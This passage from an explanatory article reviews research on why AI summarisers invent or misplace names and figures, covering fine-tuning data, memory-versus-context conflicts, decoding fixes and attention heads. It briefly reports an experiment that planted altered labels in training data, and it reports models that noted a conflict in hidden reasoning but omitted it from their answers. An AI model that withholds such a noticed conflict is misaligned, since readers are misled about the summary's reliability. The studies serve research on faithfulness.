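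That is good evidence that the references matter, but its scope is limited. Nan and colleagues left out dates, times and numerals because they can be written in so many ways that a program has difficulty matching them. The experiment therefore did not directly test invented figures. They also filtered the test set from 11,299 articles to 7,574. This removed the articles that had lost a name when their opening sentence was taken out, which are the ones where a model would be expected to guess most often.

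The matching rule is also generous, counting a name as found if any part of it appears in the source, so "Obama" can match "Barack Obama". "Nigel Goldsmith" passes because the article contains "Goldsmith", and "Zac Goldwin" passes too. The name "Jack Lam" also would not have caused the filter to remove the example about the rugby player's contract from the training data. Filtering reduced the number of names that came wholly from outside the article, but this experiment can't show whether it would also stop a model from putting the wrong first name in front of a real surname.

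The rule probably also explains much of the gap between automatic and human counts. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) used Nan and colleagues' method to check T5, a small model fine-tuned on XSum, and flagged about 21% of its summaries. Human annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries from other models trained on the same data. T5's decoder always chose the most likely token, so even cautious decoding evidently leaves many added names in place.

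In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) planted errors in training data. Where "England" appeared in both an XSum article and its reference summary, they changed it to "China" in the summary half the time. In one altered summary, China reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup through a goal by Lucy Bronze, who plays for England. They made 2,383 such changes, affecting about 1.2% of the training data. They chose swaps that a model would make after training on the altered data but not otherwise, so that any such error must have come from the planted examples.

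The planted errors tested a method for tracing mistakes back to training data. The method takes a model's wrong summary and a corrected version, then briefly trains one copy of the model towards the correction and another towards the mistake. Training examples that the first copy predicts worse than the second are likely to have encouraged the error. Ladhak and colleagues applied it to a BART model that had been trained on *New York Times* summaries and had named people who were not in the articles. When they removed the examples the method identified and retrained the model, invented names fell by 70%. So the effect also occurs outside the BBC's introductions, although those are an extreme case.

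### When the habit appears

Unsupported details can also be found by looking for what a model struggles to predict. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a news dataset, and found that 35% required a fact missing from the text a model would receive. One passage reported that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and the headline added "Thursday". These headlines had an average loss (a measure of prediction error) of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. On those figures, they made up about a third of the examples but nearly half of the total loss, so they had a disproportionate influence on what the model learned.

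Kang and Hashimoto propose loss truncation, which means training normally for a while and then skipping the examples with the highest loss. On Gigaword they skipped 60% of the examples, far more than the 35% that needed new facts. They also had the model generate many headlines and chose from the 10% to which it gave the highest probability. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The average was 3.79 for this system, 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search, and 3.63 for the human headlines. Because the system combined two changes, we can't tell from the ratings how much of the gain came from truncation.

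Goyal and colleagues saved copies of BART and PEGASUS, another summarisation model, at ten stages of fine-tuning and had each copy summarise 800 articles. On XSum, the models learned early to copy from the article, and the share of sentences with errors gradually rose later, though the researchers had expected it to fall. An automatic classifier judged the errors, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. One reference summary was about a suspect package at a Belfast MP's offices. The model soon gave a high probability to "package", which is in the article, but took much longer to learn "Party", which isn't.

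The derivation gives reason to expect this. A model can predict a supported word by looking at the source, a skill that works on every example. To predict an unsupported word, it has to learn what journalists tend to add or memorise the particular case.

Goyal and colleagues then adapted loss truncation to skip single tokens instead of whole summaries. In the second half of training, they ignored the 50% of tokens with the highest loss. In the rugby example, these included "Jack", "Championship" and "2018". This lowered the error rate, whereas skipping whole summaries did not improve on ordinary training. They suggest that skipping whole summaries didn't help because a bad XSum reference typically has only three or four wrong words out of twenty, too few to stand out in the summary's average loss.

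The method also makes mistakes. It dropped "two" from "two-year" but kept "year", which is easy to predict after "two". For a time it also dropped "Bristol", even though the article mentions it. High loss is a sign that the article doesn't support a word, but supported words can have high loss too.

### Models that follow instructions

Few people now get their summaries from a model fine-tuned on XSum. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest comparison between fine-tuned models and newer ones trained to follow instructions. Instruct Davinci, in the table below, is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in this newer way. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful, for 100 articles from XSum and 100 from CNN/DailyMail. A score of 1 would mean that every worker found every summary faithful.

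| Summaries | XSum articles | CNN/DailyMail articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction and five example summaries | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The articles within each column are the same, so XSum's stories cannot be unusually hard to summarise faithfully. Instruct Davinci almost always summarised them faithfully when instructed only to summarise the article in one sentence. Size was not the deciding factor either, because a much smaller instruction-following model scored 0.81 on XSum, well above Pegasus. Zhang and colleagues believed that model to have 350 million parameters, compared with Davinci's 175 billion.

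In the last row, putting five XSum references in the prompt cut the model's score from 0.97 to 0.77, with no change to its weights. Five references from CNN/DailyMail, most of which are faithful, made almost no difference. A handful of examples can apparently teach a model to add details the article lacks.

Some of the drop may also come from ordinary mistakes in paraphrasing. XSum's references reword the article heavily, so the examples may have led the model to reword more and copy less, and Goyal and colleagues found that errors generally rise as summaries move further from the article's wording. Zhang and colleagues did not sort the errors by type, so it is unclear how much of the drop this explains. Either way, anyone who puts sample summaries in a prompt to set a house style has reason to check that the samples stick to their articles. This includes newsrooms that use their own opening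 paragraphs as samples, because XSum's references were made the same way.

People who press a browser's summary button supply no examples, and their situation is closest to the third row. The 2026 browser audit fits with this, since its annotator found few sentences with made-up claims or added background, whereas most of the one-sentence summaries in the 2020 study contained outside material. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, and models have improved in many other ways since. Still, XSum's references look like the main reason the older rates were so high, but they can explain little of the outside material that still appears in summaries.

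### Facts that are new to the model

Current models are still fine-tuned on example answers to all sorts of requests. Those answers may state facts that the model never learned in its original training. The model would then be in much the same position as one trained on "Jack Lam".

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first asked the model each question 170 times with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

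The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, it had learned few of them and they had done almost no harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its answers to other questions got worse. A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

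After learning a set of only known facts, the model should therefore answer about 44% of test questions correctly, compared with about 36% if half the facts were unknown. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on only unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, compared with 96% when they stopped training early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. They conclude that the model was learning a general behaviour of giving answers that have no basis in its existing knowledge.

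The harm appeared late, as Goyal and colleagues also saw in summarisation. In both cases, the model first learned what it could work out from the article or its own knowledge, and began guessing later.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline. The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered everything. It avoided many wrong answers but also withheld some right ones, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly instead of 43%.

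A later study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the damage from fine-tuning on new facts depends less on their overall share than on whether the training set also contains familiar facts of the same kind. The researchers invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught a small Qwen model some of these biographies and kept others back as new material for fine-tuning. When every fact of one kind was new, for instance every university, the model's accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people it had learned about before. Even a small number of new facts did serious damage if the training set contained no familiar facts of that kind.

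Dang and colleagues also examined the model's internal workings and found that, after training on new facts, it gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words as it produced the answer. Including a few familiar facts near the end of training largely restored both the weight on the name and the accuracy. If something similar happened in summarisation, a model would rely on the general pattern of a news story and give too little weight to the people in it, but none of these studies tested that.

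Some developers guard against this problem. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to information the models had already learned. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers, but this doesn't remove the risk by itself. Kang and colleagues found that their model guessed at unfamiliar questions when declining to answer was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

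All of these experiments on new facts used questions with no accompanying article, and Gekhman and colleagues say that their findings still need testing on longer texts. Summarization differs because the article supplies most of what the model needs. An example like the rugby player's contract should teach the model to fill gaps in an article from memory if it had already come across Jack Lam of Bristol, and to guess if it hadn't. Both probably happen, since true additions were about as common as false or unconfirmed ones in the BART summaries that Cao and colleagues labelled.

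## When does what a model already knows override the article?

A model can fill gaps in an article with knowledge from its training, as when the article mentions only "Mr Juncker" and the summary adds "Jean-Claude". That knowledge can also override the article, so that the summary gives a different name, number or date. An override is the more puzzling mistake, because the correct detail was in the model's input.

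### How memory and the article compete

A token's probability depends on both the article and the model's stored knowledge, and the two can favour different answers. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from LLaMA, an early Meta model. Given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many the country had won, LLaMA answered "Two", which had been correct until the end of 2022.

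Suppose, with made-up figures, that without the document the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and "Three" 0.1, which is odds of 9 to 1. With the document, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The document has shifted the odds towards "Three" by a factor of six, but "Two" is still ahead:

odds with the document = odds without it ÷ shift = 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5

If the model had started at even odds, the same shift would have put "Three" ahead by 6 to 1. A frequent association can therefore outweigh a rarer fact in the article even when the model has taken that fact into account. The formula doesn't explain the size of the shift, which depends on how the model learned to use the text in front of it. The experiments below are meant to measure that.

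### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, deliberately created such conflicts. They took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers and replaced the answer throughout the accompanying passage, usually with another of the same type. One altered passage described the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question was who the country had fought in the First World War. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage, so it could evidently handle them.

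The models were versions of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. One trained on Natural Questions, a general collection, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. Another trained on NewsQA, whose questions are about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time.

Many answers matched neither the altered answer in the passage nor the original one. In a sample of 40 of these, nearly half did not appear in the passage. One altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". When a model's memory conflicts with the text, it can produce an answer found in neither.

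Longpre and colleagues summarise the results with a memorisation ratio: the number of original answers divided by the number of original and substituted answers together. They also retrained the model with altered passages among its examples:

| Questions put to the model trained on Natural Questions | Memorisation ratio | After training with altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from its own training set | 29.5% | 2.6% |
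| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New questions, answers not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Questions from NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% |

Most of the overriding involved answers that had appeared in the fine-tuning data. It almost disappeared on new questions whose answers were not in that data, although the model must have learned many of those facts in its original training. The last column shows that training on different examples can remove part of this tendency. The model repeated memorised answers more when the passages used in training often lacked the answer.

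Larger models were worse. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million parameters to 11 billion, with no sign of levelling off. But *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a limit to the effect. A model trained to read many passages at once repeated memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time on Natural Questions, and less than 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

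### Changing a person's name

The most direct evidence from summarisation concerns nationality. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each stating the person's nationality, and replaced only the name with one from another country. In one, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, still "a former athlete from France" and five times French champion over 100 metres. A BART model fine-tuned on XSum wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

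They counted how often a summary gave the nationality that went with the new name instead of the one in the text. They also asked the models, before any fine-tuning, to complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of …":

| Origin of the new name | Wrong nationality, BART | Wrong nationality, PEGASUS | BART's correct guesses from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
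| European | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| Asian | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| African | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |

The more reliably a model could guess a nationality from a name, the more often it wrongly put that nationality in a summary. Across countries, the correlation was about 0.8 for both models. African names fit this pattern less well. BART guessed their nationality more than twice as often as it did for American names, but made only slightly more errors in its summaries.

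BART's training data probably included Wikipedia, so it might have been drawing on facts about the real Tsukahara, who is Japanese. Ladhak and colleagues tested this with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rate was still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, against 4% for German and 2% for French. BART therefore overrode the text mostly because it associated certain kinds of names with certain nationalities. A model can wrongly change the nationality of somebody who doesn't appear in its training data, which is a particular risk in news about private citizens.

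Fine-tuning BART on CNN/DailyMail or the *New York Times* instead of XSum lowered the error rates, but the same nationalities remained the most affected. PEGASUS made fewer errors than BART, probably because it copied about eight tokens at a time from the article, while BART copied about two. The original training seems to have determined which names were at risk, while fine-tuning seems to have determined how often the models got them wrong.

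The test used biographies rather than news stories, and both models are old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on a current model.

### Altering a value by degrees

If a model weighs its memory against the text, the outcome should depend on how far apart they are and how confident the model is. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both factors by asking six models 1,294 questions, each paired with a document containing either the right answer or an altered one. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names in ways that ranged from slight to comical.

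Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. The right answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 from the correct document and 45 from an altered one, but kept its own 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. In general, models followed the document less often as its value moved further from their own answer. They also followed it less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

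Sometimes the model's response fell between its prior answer and the document's. GPT-4o's prior answer for the year a congressman became chairman of a committee was 1975. When given a document altered to give the year as 1987, it answered 1977.

Overall, leading models by 2024 were much more likely to repeat a document's error than to replace its correct information with their own wrong answer. The six models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases where only the document was right. Where only the model was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

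### Current models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a simpler test on newer models, using 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each model saw one sentence stating a wrong answer, followed by the question. In a second version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence in the next turn of the conversation. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer from the sentence:

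| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

In the first column, all the models except Llama almost always followed the text, whether the fact was famous or obscure. Fame mattered more once a model had given its own answer. Claude then followed text that contradicted its answer for 95% of the most obscure facts but only 72% of the best known. Discussing a story with a chatbot before pasting in the article may therefore make the summary less faithful.

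The instruction made the largest difference for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. When explicitly told to use the document, all five models followed the wrong sentence essentially every time. A request to summarise the article resembles that instruction.

This test is easy in two ways. A sentence that states the answer just before the question is hard to miss, whereas a news article may give a fact once among hundreds of words. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so they often had no correct answer of their own to keep. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the second problem by using questions on psychology, economics and health that all five of its models could reliably answer, then adding a plausible document that argued for a wrong answer. The models still adopted the document's answer in most cases, although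 GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own more often than the others. Models resisted best on an older test, FaithEval, whose false claims are easier to spot.

The closest modern counterpart to the 2021 experiment is *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026). It takes the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaces every name, date and number with a fictitious one. Rules keep each altered article consistent, so parts still add up to their totals and events stay in order. All nine models did significantly worse with the altered articles on questions that required some reasoning and whose answers had changed. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. Yet the models rarely gave the original, real-world answer.

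A model that recalled the Apollo programme instead of reading about its fictitious twin would have given Apollo's real dates. That finding suggests instead that familiarity helps a model read, and that taking it away causes other mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost seven points even on questions that only required finding a stated fact. News is full of people and places that models have barely encountered, so a model may lack this help even when it has no memory that conflicts with the article.

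Today's models are thus unlikely to contradict something an article states plainly when they summarise it. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between memory and text have little effect on tasks that need little knowledge, but substantially harm performance on tasks that depend on it. Summarising is more like the first kind of task when the summary stays close to the article, and more like the second when it adds titles, first names and background. The article often contains nothing about these added details that could contradict the model's memory.

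### Where the article is silent

Cao and colleagues compared each name's probability without the article (its prior) and with it (its posterior) to separate true additions from false ones in BART's summaries.

False additions tended to have low prior and posterior probabilities. True additions tended to have a high posterior probability, even though the article did not state them. In the Juncker example, a model that has read about him can identify him from his surname and the mention of the European Parliament. A model without such knowledge can only guess, as with Jack Lam's first name, so it gives each candidate a low probability.

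Cao and colleagues gave a simple program the two probabilities and whether the name appears in the article. The program labels each name based on the 20 most similar examples that people had already labelled. It separated true details from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a rule that treats everything missing from the article as false. But when it sorted details into three classes (supported, true addition and false addition), it identified only 56% of the false additions, so some wrong names evidently have high probabilities too.

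The prior came from a general version of BART and the posterior from a version trained on news summaries, so a rise from one to the other can reflect that extra training as well as the article. To find out where the knowledge came from, Cao and colleagues compared a model trained on XSum with one trained on CNN/DailyMail. Many true additions had a high posterior only in the XSum model. When the gap was very large, the name appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training articles, compared with 0.77 times in the ten most similar from CNN/DailyMail. As in the swapped-answer experiment, much of what looked like general knowledge had come from fine-tuning.

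In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) used Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entries, to trace summary details missing from the article to facts about things it does mention. In XSum's reference summaries, 59.9% of the places do not appear in the article, and 31.6% of those missing places are one link away from something that does appear. Following two or three links found almost no more, although adding the second link raised the average number of facts to search from 790 to 5,365.

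One example is a fire at a plastics plant in Wimblington, a village in Cambridgeshire. The article never names the county, but the journalist's summary added "Cambridgeshire", and a model's summary placed the fire in "Oxfordshire". A model that strongly associated Wimblington with Cambridgeshire would probably have got it right. When that association is weak, the model can instead name a county that appears more often in the news.

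However, most of the missing places were not one link away in Wikidata. Wikidata is incomplete and may lack some of the necessary links, but others must rest on facts that only the reporter had.

### Context-aware decoding

If memory outweighs evidence that the model has already registered, then giving the evidence more weight should correct the answer without any retraining. Shi and colleagues do this with a method called context-aware decoding. It runs the model with and without the article at every step and adjusts each token's probability:

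adjusted probability ∝ P(with article) × [P(with article) ÷ P(without article)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the method does nothing. In the World Cup example, with α = 0.5:

- "Two" scores 0.6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9)^0.5 = 0.49
- "Three" scores 0.4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.1)^0.5 = 0.80

After rescaling, "Two" has a probability of 0.38 and "Three" 0.62, so the answer changes to "Three". With α = 1, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.80. The method keeps the starting odds of 9 to 1 for "Two" but raises the factor by which the document shifts them toward "Three" from 6 to 6^(1+α). At α = 1 that factor is 36, so the odds become 9 to 36, or 4 to 1 in favour of "Three".

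Shi and colleagues tried context-aware decoding on Longpre's altered passages with α = 1. It raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7% for the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The weights hadn't changed, so the model must already have been responding to the new answer in those cases, but too weakly. This is good evidence that some errors occur because stored knowledge outweighs the text, though that isn't the whole cause. The method also raised accuracy on the unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so part of the gain came from making better use of the text in general. More than 60% of the answers from altered passages were still wrong.

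The method helped FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, much less. Its larger version already gave the altered answer 73.0% of the time, and the method raised that to 77.1%. FLAN-T5's training had included the original questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is consistent with newer results on models that follow instructions.

For summaries, Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5. LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factuality, rose from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum and from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail. One XSum article reported the death of an Irish actor and gave only his surname, Lally. Ordinary decoding produced "Pat Lally", aged 82, but the actor was Mick Lally, who was 64. With the adjustment, the summary called him "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel", two television series named in the article.

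This worked even though the article gave no first name, because the formula boosts words that the article makes more probable. Reading the article makes "Lally" and "Glenroe" far more probable, so the method boosts them and "Pat" loses by comparison. If the article leaves all the candidates' probabilities unchanged, every ratio is 1 and the method has no effect. It is therefore a poor test of errors where the model has already written words that call for a county name, for example, and the article doesn't help it choose one.

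The adjustment can also create errors. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.99 without a passage and 0.90 with it, while a wrong one rises from 0.001 to 0.10. With the passage, the right answer is still nine times as likely as the wrong one. But the passage has made the wrong answer a hundred times more likely, so with α = 0.5 it scores 0.10 × 10 = 1.00, against 0.86 for the right one. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports real cases of this kind. In one, a passage correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films. The model gave his name under ordinary decoding, but context-aware decoding changed it to Richard Harris, who had played the part first.

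### News from after training

A model's stored knowledge stops at some date, and news articles are mostly about what happened later. Wu and colleagues' tests included 238 questions with numerical answers, drawn from Associated Press stories of March 2024. GPT-4o answered 8.8% correctly without the article and 97.1% with it. Claude Opus went from 10.9% to 96.6%. GPT-4o also gave its answers about news an average probability of 0.47, the lowest of any subject, compared with 0.82 for drug doses. Models have little stored knowledge of new events to conflict with the article, so stale knowledge causes most of its errors on other facts.

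Facts that used to be true are more likely to cause errors. Suppose a model's training text contains 990 mentions of Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and 10 of Friedrich Merz, because the training data ended soon after Merz took office in May 2025. If the model's probabilities match those counts, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of Scholz. A current model should still use the right name if the article mentions Chancellor Merz. If the article says only "the chancellor", the odds may hardly change, and a summary that adds a name will probably add the wrong one. Assistants in the EBU's tests did name outdated office-holders, as this would predict, though they also relied on old web pages.

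The same can happen with a record, a running total or a person's age when the article mentions it without giving the current value. The most recent value appears least often in the training text, unless the developer adds new material.

It is less clear how strongly models hold on to an outdated fact when the article gives the new one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) points out that a changing fact leaves contradictory versions in the training data, which can make a model less certain of its own answer. That should make the model more likely to accept a new article's version. In tests that included changing and disputed facts, a fact's popularity was not the best predictor of whether models accepted new text about it. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity did predict resistance to new text, while the number of edits to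 a subject's Wikidata entry did not. But the questions in that study were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change.

### When the article is wrong

A model is sometimes right to override the article. The browser audit found a summary that corrected a book title the article had got wrong. Tao and Agrawal show that models can also make mistakes by deferring too readily to a source. They selected questions that models answered correctly without help, then added passages containing a tempting but wrong detail. When asked when the United States normalised relations with China, the model gave the right date, January 1, 1979, but it changed its answer to "1978" after reading a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year. Newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2, also replaced correct answers after reading such passages.

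A model could use its confidence to choose between its own answer and the document's. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that ranks the model's confidence in its own answer against its other answers from memory, and its confidence in the document-based answer against its other document-based answers. The model then gives whichever answer ranks higher. With this rule, GPT-4o followed a wrong document in 10.7% of cases, down from 30.4%, but kept its own wrong answer when the document was right in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

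In that test, cases where only the model was right were about as common as cases where only the document was right, and the rule prevented about three times as many errors as it caused. If the same rates hold elsewhere, the rule reduces errors overall only when the model is right in at least a quarter of such disagreements. A model might meet that standard on drug doses, but it is unlikely to on the details of this week's news, where a stored value that contradicts the article will usually be out of date. The same process can correct an article or introduce an error. Whether a model restores a book's proper title or names a former chancellor in place of the current one, it is replacing what it has read with what it learned in training.

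A model could tell the reader that the article conflicts with what it has learned, instead of choosing between them. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of answers mentioned a conflict with the document, and every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their intermediate reasoning, which chat services usually hide, but then left it out of the answer.

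## How can a model misplace a name or figure that is in the article?

Some wrong details come from combining parts of the article incorrectly, rather than from a conflict with stored knowledge. A BART model credited the United Nations with a count of 310,000 dead in Syria. The number and the organisation were both in the article, but the model was wrong to connect them. Newer models still make this kind of mistake, and claims credited to the wrong person or group were the most common fault in the 2026 browser audit.

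To report a name or figure correctly, a model has to find the right one in the article and link it to the right person or event. Both steps depend on a mechanism called attention.

### How attention works

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which it updates in a series of layers. At first the vector for "six" reflects little more than the word itself. After several layers it can also reflect the context, for instance that this "six" is the number of deaths in an eruption.

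Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains many small units called attention heads. When the model is choosing its next token, each head compares the current position with every earlier token and gives each one a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

The head adds information from each token to the vector at the current position, in proportion to these weights. Small differences in score matter a good deal, because a token that scores two points higher than another gets about 7.4 times the weight.

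Several of the studies below used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. It has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time. Researchers think these networks hold much of a model's stored knowledge.

### A network that could copy words

Earlier summarisers, which had a single attention mechanism, often failed to copy words correctly. They had to rebuild each word from its vector, and similar names have similar vectors. Researcher Abigail See's blog post *Taming Recurrent Neural Networks for Better Summarization* gives "Anna" turning into "Emily" and "Delhi" into "Mumbai" as typical results. These summarisers also could not produce words missing from their fixed list. One article reported that Andy Murray had beaten Dominic Thiem 3-6, 6-4, 6-1. "Thiem" was not on the list, and the summary named the loser as Bedene, another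 player in the article. It also gave the first set as 6-3.

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, added a way to copy. Their pointer-generator network can either generate a word from its list or point to one in the article:

P(word) = g × P(word from the list) + (1 − g) × attention on that word in the article

The network recalculates g, the probability of generating, at every step. g averaged 0.17 in finished summaries. At that value, a name with 60% of the attention has a probability of at least 0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.50 of being the next word, even if it isn't in the network's vocabulary. According to See and colleagues, this network's factual details were "almost always copied correctly".

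A model can copy phrases correctly from an article and still combine them wrongly. In one CNN story, Nigeria's newly elected president, Muhammadu Buhari, promised to fight the corruption that had long plagued the country and to curb violence in the northeast. In the summary by See and colleagues' network, he promised to fight "corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". Both phrases come from the article, but the article links the northeast to violence, not corruption. See and colleagues call this summary accurate but repetitive, so they seem to have missed the error. In a plainer case from the blog post, the network's output had Argentina beating Germany 2-0 when Germany had won.

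Copying doesn't prevent this because the formula uses how much attention each word receives but contains nothing about who beat whom. The network can copy "Argentina" correctly and still put it on the wrong side of "beat". The joins between copied fragments are a likely weak point, because See and colleagues found that g was among its highest there, which means that the network was relying more on general patterns of what usually comes next. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, trace the factual errors of such networks to attention moving wrongly from one part of the article to another.

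### Heads that retrieve text

Current models have no separate copying mechanism, but some of their attention heads learn to do the same job. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking about it. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. They counted a head as copying a token if the token with the most weight was in the hidden sentence and was also the token that the model produced next. Each head then gets a score:

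retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies ÷ tokens in the hidden sentence

A head that copies nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each of several open models and averaged the results. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

On its own, this is a correlation, because a head might give a word the most weight without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Wu and colleagues switched off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, and every model's score on the hidden-sentence test dropped below 50. Switching off 50 other heads at random lowered scores much less. Without the top retrieval heads, the models remained fluent but made things up, and one recommended going to the beach.

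They also tested this with questions that GPT-4 wrote about paragraphs from news articles. The articles were recent, so that the model under test, Mistral 7B, could not have learned the answers in training. Switching off retrieval heads reduced its scores by 9.2% in one test and 23.1% in another, while switching off random heads made no significant difference.

These interventions are good evidence that a model needs its retrieval heads to copy from an article. They don't show that ordinary errors happen because the heads fail, since nobody switches them off in ordinary use. To study ordinary errors, Wu and colleagues could only observe intact models answering incorrectly. In some cases the retrieval heads put most of their attention on the first token of the input, which carries little information, and the model invented an answer. In others the heads attended to the wrong passage, and the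 model copied something irrelevant. One would expect to see this second pattern when a summary reports a real figure from the wrong paragraph.

Later work still finds the heads this way, including *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which is about improving how they handle long texts.

### How a model keeps details with their owners

A model also has to connect each name or figure with the right details, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

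They propose that the model adds a kind of tag to each vector, and that things that belong together get matching tags:

- vector for "France" = meaning of "France" + tag 1
- vector for "Thailand" = meaning of "Thailand" + tag 2

Alice's vector would carry the first tag and Bob's the second. If this is right, exchanging the tags should exchange the facts, even though every word in the text stays the same. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags from 500 samples and used it to swap them inside a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the text:

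| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the people | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

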